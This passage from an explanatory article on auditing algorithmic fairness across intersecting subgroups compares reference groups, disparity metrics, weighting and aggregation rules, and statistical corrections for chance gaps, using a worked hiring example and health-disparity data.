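The largest group is often also the dominant one, as in the hiring example, but which group is largest depends partly on the categories used. Suppose the firm also recorded whether applicants were over 40. If half of the 400 white men and 250 of the 300 white women were under 40, the largest subgroup would be white women under 40. The reference point would then move from white men's 50% rate to the rate for those women, even though the applications and the firm's decisions were the same.

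### The best-off group

One reference point is the best-off group, which an evaluator can identify from the data alone. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) has auditors identify this "favored group" from selection or scoring rates. If another group's rate is less than 0.8 times the favored group's (the four-fifths threshold), the audit evidence must justify that group's disadvantage. Healthy People 2010, a set of US national health goals, also used the best-off group as its reference point, to emphasise how much improvement was possible.

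Using the best-off group's rate as the baseline assumes that every group could reach it. This is reasonable for something like a vaccination rate, but less obviously so for hiring with a limited number of places, where the best-off group's rate may be high partly because other groups' rates are low. If the firm selected 60% of every subgroup, as it did for white women, it would need 600 places instead of 490.

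When the best-off group is the reference point, all the gaps point the same way, which makes the results easy to read. But that group can include subgroups that fare badly. SHADAC gives the example of Covid-19 in the US, where Asian Americans as a whole had a lower burden of deaths than the general population. In more detailed data, Chinese patients had the highest death rate of any racial or ethnic group. An evaluator who used Asian Americans as the reference point would have included some of the people most at risk in the standard for everyone else.

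The greatest weakness of using the best-off group as a baseline is that it is unstable. In a New York State report on access to health care, White patients did best on many measures, but Hispanic patients did best on early-stage cervical cancer. Small subgroups make the problem worse. Including the 18 Asian women from the previous section's example would raise the best-off rate from 60% to 89%, but would change the population rate by less than one point.

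The gap also shrinks if the best-off group does worse. If the firm cut white women's rate from 60% to 50%, Black women's gap would fall from 30 points to 20, even if the firm selected no more Black women than before.

Where no category is a natural starting point, as with race and sex, Johfre and Freese recommend using the group with the lowest predicted value as the reference, because the differences are then positive and easier to understand. The NCHS researchers recommend using the more favourable rate as the reference in any comparison of two groups. The two rules agree for deaths and error rates, where the lowest figure is the best, but conflict for selection rates, where the highest is. In the hiring example, Johfre and Freese's rule would make Black women the reference group, and the table would show advantages of 10 points for Black men, 20 for white men and 30 for white women. This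 table would contain the same facts as a table of shortfalls but draw attention to who is ahead and by how much.

### Metrics that compare every pair

The min-max ratio, which Ghosh and colleagues proposed, builds the best-off group into a summary score:

min-max ratio = lowest subgroup rate ÷ highest subgroup rate

A ratio of 1 means parity. The hiring example gives 30/60 = 0.5. In the bar exam data, Asian women had the lowest false negative rate (0.24%) and Black men had the highest (6.5%), so the ratio is about 0.04.

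The rates between the highest and lowest don't affect the ratio. The firm could cut Black men's selection rate from 40% to 31% and the ratio would still be 0.5. The evaluator still has to calculate every subgroup's rate to find the two extremes. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* objects that this is a problem when data on some subgroups are sparse.

Differential fairness, the measure from Foulds and colleagues that scored the hiring example at 0.69, seems at first to need no reference group. For any two subgroups s and s′ and any outcome y, it limits the ratio of their chances:

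e^−ε ≤ P(y | s) ÷ P(y | s′) ≤ e^ε

Here P(y | s) is the chance that a member of subgroup s gets outcome y. Foulds and colleagues prove that this amounts to comparing only the highest and lowest subgroup rates for each outcome. The evaluator subtracts the logarithm of the lowest rate from the logarithm of the highest, and ε is the largest difference across outcomes. The most favoured subgroup is therefore the reference point, although nobody chose it. If selection is the outcome with the widest ratio, as in the hiring example, the min-max ratio equals e^−ε, so the two measures contain the same information. In that example, e^−0.69 ≈ 0.5.

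Differential fairness and the min-max ratio differ when rejection is the more unequal outcome, because differential fairness also covers rejections. Foulds and colleagues give the example of a firm that hires anyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test. One group's scores average 10 and another's average 12, both with a standard deviation of 1. The firm hires 31% of the lower-scoring group and 93% of the higher-scoring group, a ratio of about 3. But it rejects 69% of the lower-scoring group and 7% of the higher-scoring group, a ratio of more than 10. Differential fairness uses the larger ratio and gives ε = 2.337. The min-max ratio for selection would be 0.33, which makes the disparity look much less severe.

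Foulds and colleagues also prove that ε for the subgroups is at least as large as ε for any of the attributes alone, because a merged group's rate is an average of its parts' rates and can't fall outside their range. In the hiring example, ε is 0.12 for sex, 0.39 for race and 0.69 for the two together. A low ε for the subgroups therefore rules out a high ε for women or for Black applicants as a whole. But adding an attribute can never lower ε, so a firm that audits four attributes will tend to look worse than one that audits two.

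Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, applied the same kind of limit to other quantities, including true and false positive rates. One of their measures, called slift or the impact ratio, compares the rates of a favourable outcome for every pair of subgroups. In their example from the 1994 US census, 30% of white men had a high income, compared with 6% of Black women. The ratio between these two groups is 5, which is enough to make ε at least 1.6.

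### The average subgroup and the average person

An evaluator who doesn't want to treat any group as the standard can use an average. The unweighted mean, which weights every subgroup equally, is 45% in the hiring example. The population rate averages over all applicants and is 49%. It is higher because the two white subgroups have higher selection rates and more applicants.

The unweighted mean gives each subgroup equal weight, whatever its size. Its weakness is that it depends on how the evaluator draws the categories. For the same 1,000 applicants, it is 49.6% if the evaluator divides them by sex, 45.5% by race and 45% by both, while the population rate is 49% in all three cases. An extreme rate in even a small subgroup can also shift the mean. Adding the 18 Asian women as a subgroup would raise it from 45% to 53.8%, and white men would go from 5 points above it to almost 4 points below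 it. In the infant mortality table, the high death rate among Black infants raises the mean to 7.6, so three of the other four groups look better than average.

The population rate is the most stable reference point that comes from the data, and readers already know it from ordinary statistics. Using it doesn't require treating any group as the norm, but it does mean judging each group against existing practice averaged over everyone, so some subgroups will come out ahead and others behind unless all the rates are equal. SHADAC notes that comparing groups with the average sets no expectation that overall performance should rise and doesn't show the full gap between the best-off and worst-off groups. In the hiring example, no group is more than 19 points from the population rate, though white women and Black women are 30 points apart.

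Large groups also pull the population rate towards themselves. The NCHS researchers show the effect with the share of mothers in Maine and Mississippi who had no prenatal care in the first three months of pregnancy. They calculated the average distance of the racial and ethnic groups from three reference points, in percentage points:

| Reference point | Maine | Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Best-off group | 8.0 | 10.8 |
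| Unweighted mean | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Population rate | 7.7 | 5.7 |

Mississippi looks more unequal by the first two measures and Maine by the third. In Maine, 95% of births were to non-Hispanic white women, so the population rate (11.0%) was almost the same as theirs (10.5%), and the other groups were a long way from it. In Mississippi, 53% of births were to white women and 43% to Black women. The population rate was 19.3%, somewhere between the two groups and fairly far from both. So the population rate can act as a majority-group baseline in one place and not in another. (The comparison also changes if the analyst weights the groups by size, which the next section takes up.)

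The population rate can change even when no subgroup's rate does. If 400 Black women applied to the firm next year instead of 100, and the firm selected the same share of each subgroup, the population rate would fall from 49% to 44.6%. Black women's gap would shrink from 19 points to 14.6, and white men's lead would grow from 1 point to 5.4. A report on progress over time could present this as an improvement for Black women, even though their selection rate had not changed.

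Elift is the ratio version of the comparison with the population rate:

elift(s) = rate of subgroup s ÷ population rate

Elift divides a group's selection rate by the rate for the whole population. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) traces it to work by Pedreschi and colleagues in 2008. In the hiring example, elift is 1.22 for white women, 1.02 for white men, 0.82 for Black men and 0.61 for Black women. Morina and colleagues require each of these ratios to lie between e^−ε and e^ε. The smallest ε that satisfies this is 0.49, set by the ratio for Black women. Slift compares every pair of groups instead, and the smallest ε for the same decisions is then 0.69. A limit of 0.5 would therefore pass the firm on elift and fail it on slift.

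### Everyone outside the subgroup

Some evaluators compare a subgroup with everyone else, which keeps the subgroup out of its own reference point. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) uses this comparison in a method for finding where language models fail. It takes the error rate on any set of test examples that fit a description and subtracts the error rate on all the other examples. This is a natural choice when there is no dominant or largest group to use as the reference, only examples that fit the description and examples that don't.

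A subgroup's gap from everyone else is always larger than its gap from the population rate, unless both are zero. Johfre and Freese give the relation:

gap from everyone else = gap from the population rate ÷ (1 − the subgroup's share of the population)

For a small subgroup such as Black women, who are a tenth of the applicants, it makes little difference whether the comparison is with the overall average or with everyone else. For a large group, the choice can greatly change how advantaged the group looks. Johfre and Freese used US survey data from 2012 to 2016 to compare how people of different races rated their own social position on a ten-point scale. White respondents were 0.10 points above the overall average but 0.28 points above everyone else, because their own ratings made up most of the overall average.

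This reference point combines groups with different selection rates. The 900 applicants who are not Black women include Black men, whom the firm selects at 40%, and white women, whom it selects at 60%, so the combined figure of 51.1% matches neither group's rate.

Each subgroup also has a different reference point, so readers can't subtract one gap from another, and ranking subgroups by gap may give a different order from ranking them by selection rate. Suppose the firm had selected 59% of white men instead of 50%. White men would be 10.7 points ahead of everyone else, while white women, still at 60%, would be only 10.6 points ahead. The measure would rank white men as more favoured although the firm selected them at a lower rate.

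The literature often fails to distinguish the rest of the population from the whole population. Foulds and colleagues present the 2018 proposal by Kearns and colleagues as a subgroup's gap from the population rate, multiplied by the subgroup's share of the population. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites the same work but gives the gap from everyone outside the subgroup, with no multiplication. For Black women in the hiring example, the first formula gives 0.019 and the second gives 0.211, so a threshold taken from one paper and applied to the other's formula would be off by a factor of about eleven.

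The name "slift" is just as unreliable. Morina and colleagues use it for the ratio between every pair of subgroups. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* uses it for the ratio of a protected group's rate to that of a single comparison group. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) uses it for the difference in rates between people with a given set of protected attributes and people without that set who are alike in other stated respects. In the hiring example, the slift for Black women under the first definition is 0.50, 0.60 or 0.75, depending on the other subgroup. If the comparison group is everyone else and no other respects are stated, it is 0.59 under the second definition and −21.1 percentage points under the third.

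### A fixed standard

The remaining option is a fixed standard that doesn't depend on any group's rate. The national target in the infant mortality table was 4.5 deaths per 1,000 births, and all five groups missed it. Only a fixed standard can show every group falling short, since at least one group always matches or beats a reference point taken from the groups' own rates. SHADAC considers a target especially suitable for deaths from drug overdoses, where the ultimate goal is zero and no group's current rate is worth aiming for.

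A fixed standard has no sampling error and doesn't change unless someone revises it. An organisation also can't close the gap by making the best-off group worse off, which SHADAC describes as a common concern about measures of health equity. But it is hard to find a number that people will accept. SHADAC suggests basing it on research into what is achievable, targets that other bodies have agreed, the best result in a comparable place, or the current average plus an expected improvement. North Carolina used past data to forecast a target for life expectancy in 2030. Critics may call a target arbitrary if no reason for it is documented, and they would be right about the 55% in the hiring example.

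If the firm selected 45% of every subgroup, each would fall 10 points short of the fixed 55% standard, and those gaps alone would suggest that something was wrong with the treatment of all four. A fixed standard can also hide inequality. If the firm selected 56% of Black women and 90% of white men, both subgroups would pass despite the 34-point difference. Whether that should count as fair is a moral question, which a later section considers.

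Fixed standards work best where one group can do better without another doing worse. A company can improve a face recognition program's accuracy for every subgroup at once, and a health service can aim to lower every group's infant mortality. But the firm in the hiring example has only 490 places for 1,000 applicants. It would need at least 550 places to select at least 55% of every subgroup, so it could not meet that standard however fairly it chose.

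## How much do ratios, weights and summary scores change the verdict?

Two evaluators can agree on the reference point and still reach different verdicts. They may measure gaps differently, one as differences and the other as ratios, or one may count selections and the other rejections. They may also weight large subgroups differently or combine the gaps by different rules.

### Counting successes or failures

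In 2000, 72% of non-Hispanic white women aged 40 and over in the US had had a mammogram in the previous two years, compared with 62% of Hispanic women. The NCHS researchers use these figures to show what happens when an analyst reports a gap as a percentage of the reference rate:

| What the analyst counts | White women | Hispanic women | Difference in points | Difference as a percentage of the Hispanic rate |
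|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who had a mammogram | 72% | 62% | +10 | +16.1% |
| Women who did not | 28% | 38% | −10 | −26.3% |

The gap is ten points in both rows, but the percentage changes because the analyst divides by 62 in the first row and by 38 in the second. The two percentages would have the same size only if the reference rate were 50%.

The choice can also reverse a trend. Between 1990 and 1998 the gap in points hardly moved, from 7.5 to 7.8. The percentage difference fell from 16.6% to 13.0% when calculated from the share of women who had a mammogram, but grew from 13.7% to 19.6% when calculated from the share who did not. An evaluator could therefore use the same survey to report either that the disparity shrank by about a fifth or that it grew by about two fifths.

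Fairness auditors can get very different ratios from the same results, depending on whether they compare accuracy or error rates. In the *Gender Shades* audit, IBM's program correctly classified 65.3% of darker-skinned women and 99.7% of lighter-skinned men, so the ratio of accuracies was 0.65. Its error rates were 34.7% and 0.3%, a ratio of more than 100. Microsoft's program made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so its error ratio is undefined, while its accuracy ratio was 0.79.

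The four-fifths rule compares selection rates rather than rejection rates, which makes it lenient when most people succeed and strict when few do. Suppose a bank approves 96% of white men's loan applications and 80% of Black women's. The ratio is 0.83, which passes, but the bank turns Black women down five times as often as white men. Now suppose an employer selects 3% of one subgroup and 2% of another. The ratio is 0.67, which fails, though the rejection rates of 97% and 98% are almost the same.

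The NCHS researchers recommend counting the adverse event whenever an analyst compares relative disparities across different health measures. This makes the results consistent, but a hiring auditor who followed the advice would have to count rejections and would no longer be applying the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates. In the hiring example, the firm selects Black women at half the rate of white women and rejects them at 1.75 times the rate. Reporting the gap in percentage points avoids the problem, because the gap is 30 points whether the auditor counts selections or rejections.

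### Differences and ratios over time

Differences also have a problem when overall rates change, because they can shrink while ratios grow. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) compares death rates from prostate cancer among Black and white men in the US. Between 1990 and 2005 the rate fell for both groups, and the difference between them fell from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000, but the ratio rose from 2.18 to 2.38. The rate for Black men fell more in absolute terms (24 per 100,000, against 13) but less in percentage terms (31%, against 36%).

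Obesity in the US moved the other way, becoming more common among men at every level of education between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. The gap between less and more educated men widened from 5.2 to 7 percentage points, but the ratio of their obesity rates fell from 1.60 to 1.41.

Some researchers prefer ratios for tracking progress. When everyone's health is improving, a falling ratio means that the worse-off group is improving at a faster rate and that the difference is falling too. Harper and colleagues reply that an analyst who reports only the ratio has taken a strict egalitarian position, which values equality regardless of how many people die. They imagine the two prostate cancer rates dropping to 2.2 and 1.0. Almost nobody would die of the disease, but the ratio of 2.2 would be slightly higher than in 1990.

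That is a good argument against using the ratio alone for deaths, but for hiring, the difference can be just as misleading. If the firm halved all its selection rates, the gap between white women and Black women would drop from 30 points to 15, while the ratio would stay at 0.5. An auditor who looked only at the difference would conclude that the firm had made progress, when it had only hired a smaller share of each group.

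Dividing by the population average can make an inequality index fall even when the groups' average distance from it hasn't changed. Harper and colleagues describe four equal-sized groups with smoking rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 10%, and then raise the third group's rate to 40%. Their index takes the average distance from a reference rate and divides it by that rate. The index rises by 11.1% if the reference is the best-off group's rate, but falls by 7.1% if it is the population rate. In the second case, the average distance is 12.5 percentage points both before and after, so the index falls only because more people smoke, which raises the population rate it is divided by.

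*Selected Comparisons of Measures of Health Disparities* (Harper and Lynch, 2007) applied several measures to US cancer data for the National Cancer Institute. In 9 of the 22 analyses (41%), Harper and Lynch found it hard to say whether a disparity was growing or shrinking without first deciding which aspects of disparity mattered. Most of these conflicts came from the choice between differences and ratios, or between weighting groups by size and counting them equally. The 41% comes from ten case studies and may not hold for cancer in general, as Harper and Lynch acknowledge, let alone for algorithms. They give priority to differences weighted by population, but suggest reporting several measures together.

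### Weighting subgroups by size

People who weight groups by size usually argue that groups matter only because of the individuals in them. Harper and colleagues point out that if a measure of health inequality counts every US county equally, each of the roughly 20,000 residents of Lamoille County, Vermont, counts 500 times as much as each of the 10 million people in Los Angeles County. Others argue that if equality between racial groups is a priority, a group's size shouldn't affect how much its disadvantage counts.

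The choice of index can have a large practical effect. Harper and colleagues found that inequality in life expectancy between counties rose by 21.2% over thirty years on an unweighted index and fell by 10.4% on a weighted one. But the two indices differ in more than weighting. The unweighted index compares every county with the one that has the highest life expectancy, so its value depends only on that county's figure and the average across counties. The highest figure rose from 85.0 to 96.1 years, probably because it came from a county with very few deaths to count. Harper and colleagues had excluded two counties with estimates of 4 and 102 years. Some or all of the 21.2% rise may therefore come from an unstable reference point.

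The comparison of prenatal care in Maine and Mississippi better isolates the effect of weighting. Maine looked more unequal when the NCHS researchers measured each racial and ethnic group's gap from the population rate and counted every group equally. When they kept the same reference point but weighted each group by its share of births, Mississippi looked more unequal. Nearly all of Maine's births were to white mothers, so their tiny gap from the population rate got most of the weight. The weighted figure therefore barely reflects American Indian mothers, who had Maine's worst rate but less than 1% of its births.

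The best-known weighted measure in machine learning comes from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, which they published at a conference in 2018. It multiplies a group's gap from the population rate by the group's share of the population:

weighted gap(g) = share of g × |rate of g − population rate|

A system passes if no group's weighted gap exceeds a limit, γ, that the evaluator chooses. In the hiring example:

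| Subgroup | Share of applicants | Gap in points | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.4 | +1 | 0.004 |
| White women | 0.3 | +11 | 0.033 |
| Black men | 0.2 | −9 | 0.018 |
| Black women | 0.1 | −19 | 0.019 |

The largest violation is for white women, the best-off subgroup. If γ were 0.02, the firm would fail because of white women alone, and Black women would be within the limit. Multiplying each violation by the 1,000 applicants gives the number of decisions that are out of line. The firm selected 33 more white women and 19 fewer Black women than it would have at the population rate.

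The set of groups also matters. If the auditor includes whole races and sexes as well as their intersections, as Kearns and colleagues allow, the largest weighted gap is 0.037, for both Black applicants and white applicants. A group and everyone outside it always have weighted gaps of the same size, because any places that one has above the population rate are places that the other lacks. The 0.033 for white women is therefore also the weighted shortfall among everyone else.

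Kearns and colleagues justify the weight on statistical grounds. An auditor can't reliably estimate the rates of very small groups, so the definition has to let the auditor ignore them. In the hiring example, a fifth subgroup with a single applicant would have a gap of about 50 points but a weighted gap of about 0.0005. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation.

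Himmelreich and colleagues object, correctly, that the weight gives small groups weaker protection. A limit of 0.02 allows white men a gap of 5 points and Black women a gap of 20. If a group makes up a share s of the applicants, its weighted gap can never exceed s × (1 − s), which is 0.0196 for a 2% share. The firm could reject every member of that group, accept everyone else and still keep the group within the limit. In a European audit with 2,592 subgroups, a subgroup of average size could never have a weighted gap above 0.0004.

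Their other objection is that collecting more data can turn a pass into a fail. Suppose γ is 0.04, so the firm passes on its four subgroups. The auditor then obtains records for 300 more Black women, whom the firm also selected at a rate of 30%. Black women now make up 31% of the data. Their gap shrinks to 14.6 points, as in the previous section, but their weighted gap rises from 0.019 to 0.045, so the firm fails even though it has treated nobody differently.

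Kearns and colleagues partly answer this, because their definition uses a group's share of the population, and the data are only used to estimate that share. An auditor who deliberately gathered extra records on Black women should still use their true share of 10%, so the weighted gap would stay at 0.019. This doesn't help if the extra women are new applicants, because the population has changed. It also doesn't answer the objection about small groups, which is more serious for an intersectional metric.

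(One of Himmelreich and colleagues' numerical examples multiplies 0.7 by 0.2 and, in the 2024 version, gives the result as 0.014. The correct product is 0.14. Both objections follow from the formula and don't depend on this example, but a reader who copied the figure could get the wrong verdict. With a limit of 0.1, for instance, 0.014 passes and 0.14 fails.)

Weighting subgroups by size guards against noise, but it also makes large subgroups count for more. An auditor can separate these effects. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* counts only the part of each subgroup's gap that exceeds sampling noise and then averages over the subgroups equally, so a small subgroup with a clear disadvantage gets the same weight as a large one.

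### Turning many gaps into one score

Monnier and colleagues describe three steps for constructing a summary score. The evaluator first compares every pair of subgroups, or each subgroup with a mean, by subtracting or dividing. An optional second step weights the gaps. The weights can favour large subgroups, to limit noise, or small ones, to make them more visible. They can also favour pairs that differ on several attributes, on the view that a gap between young white men and older Black women is worse than one between young white men and young white women.

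The last step is aggregation, for which Monnier and colleagues list four families of rules. The six pairwise gaps in the hiring example are 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 30 points, and the rules give these results:

- Norms raise each gap to a power q, add up the results and take the qth root. With q = 1 this is the plain sum, 100 points. With q = 2, large gaps count for more, and the score is 44.7. As q grows, the score approaches the largest gap, 30.
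- Ordered weighted averages sort the gaps by size and give each position a weight. If the two largest gaps get half the weight each, the score is 25 points.
- Threshold indicators give the share of gaps above a tolerance. All six gaps are above 5 points, and one in six is above 25.
- Mutual information measures how much a person's subgroup reveals about the person's outcome. It needs no pairwise comparison, and in natural-logarithm units it comes to 0.018.

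Monnier and colleagues' option of comparing each subgroup with a mean is ambiguous. Their text describes the mean performance of all subgroups, which suggests an unweighted mean, but their formula uses the population rate. In the hiring example, the unweighted mean is 45% and the population rate is 49%, and the choice affects which group has the largest gap. White women are 15 points above the unweighted mean and Black women are 15 points below it, so they tie. Black women are furthest from the population rate, at 19 points. The formula also resembles a combination that the NCHS researchers warned about, measuring from a weighted average and then counting every group equally. They thought it was as likely to confuse readers as to inform them.

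To test whether the choice of score matters, Monnier and colleagues drew up five hypothetical profiles, each with four subgroups. In one, all the subgroups have the same rate. The other four are unequal in different ways, but in each the lowest rate is 0.1 and the highest is 0.9. The worst gap is therefore 0.8 in all four, so an evaluator who looks only at that gap can't tell them apart.

The table uses invented rates to reproduce three of the patterns they describe:

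| Pattern | Subgroup rates | Worst gap | Sum of gaps | Pairs more than 10 points apart | Pairs more than 60 points apart | Furthest from unweighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual spread | 10, 40, 60, 90% | 80 | 260 | 100% | 17% | 40 |
| One isolated subgroup | 10, 90, 90, 90% | 80 | 240 | 50% | 50% | 60 |
| Two blocks | 10, 10, 90, 90% | 80 | 320 | 67% | 67% | 40 |

The isolated-subgroup pattern is the fairest by the sum of gaps but the least fair by distance from the mean. The gradual spread is the least fair with a tolerance of 10 points but the fairest with one of 60. Monnier and colleagues found similar reversals for every pair of their unequal profiles. One profile was the fairest of the four when they squared the pairwise gaps and the least fair when they counted the gaps above a threshold. A developer using the first score might stop trying to reduce bias, while one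 using the second would continue.

They then trained seven standard models, including a decision tree, a random forest and three support vector classifiers, on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from US census records who has a high income. They compared true positive rates across ten subgroups defined by race and sex. Each model ranked as the fairest on at least one score. One of the support vector classifiers ranked first on the worst pairwise gap and on mutual information, but last on every threshold indicator. The decision tree did badly on the norms but ranked first on the share of subgroup pairs more than 20 points apart.

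These changes in rank are strong evidence that a developer could choose a score to suit a favoured model, but weaker evidence that the models differ much in fairness. When only ranks are compared, seven models with nearly equal scores could change places as often as seven very different ones. Some of the changes may also be noise in the smaller subgroups.

Monnier and colleagues ran a larger simulation to measure how closely the scores agree. They drew 1,000 random profiles with four subgroups and another 1,000 with eight, ranked them by each score and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations between scores ran from 0.73 to 0.87 with four subgroups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. At 0.87, two scores disagree about which of two profiles is fairer roughly one time in fifteen, and at 0.49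 about one time in four. Agreement generally fell as the researchers increased the number of subgroups from 2 to 20, though some pairs of scores were exceptions.

Random profiles may not resemble real ones. Black women and Black men share a race and often a labour market, so their selection rates are likely to be related, and most real systems don't produce random rates between 0 and 1. The correlations for real audits could therefore be higher or lower than those for random profiles. The direction of the result is still plausible, because with more subgroups, more patterns of rates can have the same worst gap.

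Monnier and colleagues recommend choosing the score according to which pattern of disparities would be worst in the setting. For a tool that predicts reoffending, where a false positive may send someone to prison, they suggest counting the pairs of subgroups whose false positive rates are far apart. For broad inequality in income, they suggest adding up all the gaps. This is sensible, but it doesn't give the evaluator a reference score. Counting pairs that are "far apart" requires a threshold, which is a judgment about how much disparity is acceptable. The sum of the gaps grows with the number of subgroups. An average gap of 16.7 points adds up to 100 points over the six pairs in the hiring example and to 750 over the 45 pairs in the Adult data.

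These scores also don't show which group is ahead. If the firm selected 60% of Black women and 30% of white women, and its other rates stayed the same, the worst gap would still be 30 points and the sum would still be 100. Some health measures do record direction. Harper and colleagues compared smoking among American women in 1965, when it was more concentrated among the better educated, with 1983, when it was more concentrated among the less educated. An index that ignores direction rose by about 20%. The concentration index, which ranks groups by social position, went from 0.07 to −0.07, so by that measure the inequality was the same size but now fell on the less advantaged. An auditor could use such an index for education or income, but for race and sex together someone would first have to rank the subgroups by advantage. The NCHS researchers' advice, which doesn't require a ranking, is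 to always read a summary score alongside the rates for each group.

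## How large a gap would a fair system show by chance?

A fair system rarely shows a gap of exactly zero in a small sample, so zero is the wrong reference score. Suppose a hiring tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, whatever their race, sex or age, and an auditor checks it on eight subgroups of 50 people each. By luck, the tool might select 28 people from one subgroup and 21 from another. The gap between the highest and lowest selection rates would then compare the luckiest subgroup with the unluckiest.

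The auditor can work out the size of this effect in two steps. The first is the standard deviation of a single subgroup's rate, where p is the true rate and n the number of people:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.0707, or about 7 percentage points

The second is the average distance between the highest and lowest of eight such rates. For eight independent draws from a bell curve, standard statistical tables give 2.85 standard deviations, and 2.85 × 7.07 is about 20 points. The figures for other numbers of subgroups are:

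| Subgroups of 50 people | Highest minus lowest, in standard deviations | Expected gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.06 | 14.6 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 20.1 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 25.0 |

With eight subgroups, the highest rate will typically be about 60% and the lowest about 40%. The ratio is 0.67, so a fair tool would usually fail the four-fifths rule.

In practice the number of applicants is fixed, so each new attribute divides them into smaller subgroups. For 400 applicants, the expected gap is 10 points with four subgroups of 100, 20 points with eight subgroups of 50 and 35 points with sixteen subgroups of 25. An auditor who expected no gap would conclude that the same fair tool became more unfair with every attribute added. Larger samples reduce the expected gap slowly. With eight subgroups, it is still 6 points at 500 people per subgroup and 2 points at 5,000.

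In the hiring example, the firm selected 49% of all applicants. If every applicant had the same 49% chance of selection, the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup selection rates would average about 7 points across the four subgroups. This average is the chance baseline for the worst gap. The actual gap was 30 points, so chance can't explain most of it.

### Correcting a summary score

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this problem affects summary scores in general. Most scores ignore the direction of a gap, so one subgroup's good luck and another's bad luck both count as disparity instead of cancelling out. They prove that the mean distance from the average rate, the largest distance from it, and the variance of the rates are all too high on average. They also simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, and found the same upward bias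 in the worst gap, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, and an inequality index.

For the variance, the size of the bias is known exactly:

expected variance of the measured rates = true variance + average sampling variance

The correction is therefore to subtract the average sampling variance, a method that the statistician Cochran introduced in 1954 for a different problem. In the hiring example, the four rates have a variance of 166.7 squared points. The sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, is 6.3 for white men, 8 for white women, 12 for Black men and 21 for Black women, which averages 11.8. The corrected variance is 154.9, so the standard deviation falls only from 12.9 points to 12.4. For the eight subgroups of 50, by contrast, the sampling variance is 50 squared points and so is the expected variance of the measured rates. The correction removes all of it on average. (A single audit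 can produce a negative result, which Lum and colleagues set to zero.)

A corrected score still needs a margin of error. Auditors often estimate it with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. The original data already contain sampling noise and the redrawing adds more, so the auditor has to subtract nearly twice as much from each redrawn score as from the original score. Lum and colleagues tested this with 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in every group. The 95% intervals from the single correction never contained the true variance of zero in 1,000 trials, while those from the double correction contained it 99.7% of the time. When true accuracy ranged from 10% to 90% across the groups, the single-correction intervals contained the true variance 67.6% of the time and the double-correction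 intervals 94.9% of the time.

The correction can change whether an evaluator concludes that there is a disparity. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult census data and measured how much its true positive rate varied by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which suggested that the disparity was real, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. Lum and colleagues also warn that a system with a small measured disparity isn't necessarily fair.

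### Shuffling the group labels

An auditor can build a chance baseline for almost any summary score with a permutation test, which needs no formula for the noise. In the hiring example it would work like this:

1. Keep the firm's 1,000 decisions as they are, and randomly shuffle the race and sex labels among the applicants.
2. Calculate the worst gap between the shuffled subgroups.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
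4. Find the share of shuffles in which the worst gap is at least as large as the real one.

The shuffled gaps would average about 7 points, and fewer than one in 100,000 would reach 30. Each shuffle contributes its own worst gap, so the comparison accounts for the auditor picking the worst of six pairs.

Naive shuffling works for selection rates but can fail for error rates. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) explains that this happens because shuffling tests whether two groups are alike in every respect, whereas an auditor usually wants to know only whether one metric is equal. For example, two groups can have the same false negative rate but very different numbers of people who belong in the positive class.

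In a simulated example, two groups had 200 people each, with 80% of group A and 20% of group B in the positive class. The classifier was right 90% of the time for both groups, so it was fair as measured by false negative rate. That rate is based on about 160 people in group A but only about 40 in group B, so the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Shuffling the group labels puts about 100 people from the positive class in each group, which lowers the standard deviation to 4.2 points. The chance baseline is then too narrow, and chance differences can be mistaken for discrimination. In 10,000 simulations, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 12% of the time.

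The remedy is to studentize the gap, which means dividing it by an estimate of its standard error, in both the real data and every shuffle. This lowered the false alarm rate in the simulation to 4.9%, while an ordinary bootstrap gave 10.8%. Another option is to shuffle group labels separately among people who belong in the positive class and people who don't, so that each group keeps its original numbers of both. The same mistake appears in published software. DiCiccio and colleagues also simulated a different kind of error, in which a model's errors varied more at some ages than others but were uncorrelated with age, and found that the open tool FairTest raised a false alarm 75% of the time.

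### The u-value

If a permutation test finds no significant gap, readers may wrongly conclude that the system is fair. Wastvedt and colleagues designed their unfairness value, or u-value, to discourage this. They shuffle the protected attributes as above and choose a tolerance, δ, for the summary score:

u = share of shuffles in which the real score exceeds the shuffled score by more than δ

The test assumes that the model's unfairness exceeds δ unless the data contradict this null hypothesis. A low u-value rejects the hypothesis and counts in the model's favour, whereas a low p-value is ordinarily evidence against a fair system. This reversal shifts the burden of proof to the model's defenders. In the hiring example, with δ set at 5 points, the real gap of 30 points exceeds nearly every shuffled gap by more than 5, so u is close to 1 and the null hypothesis is not rejected.

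Wastvedt and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicted which Covid-19 patients would become severely ill, using records of 3,519 patients in six subgroups defined by age and race. With a tolerance of 0.1, the u-value was low enough to reject unfairness for the variance of the gaps, but too high to do so for the average gap or the largest gap.

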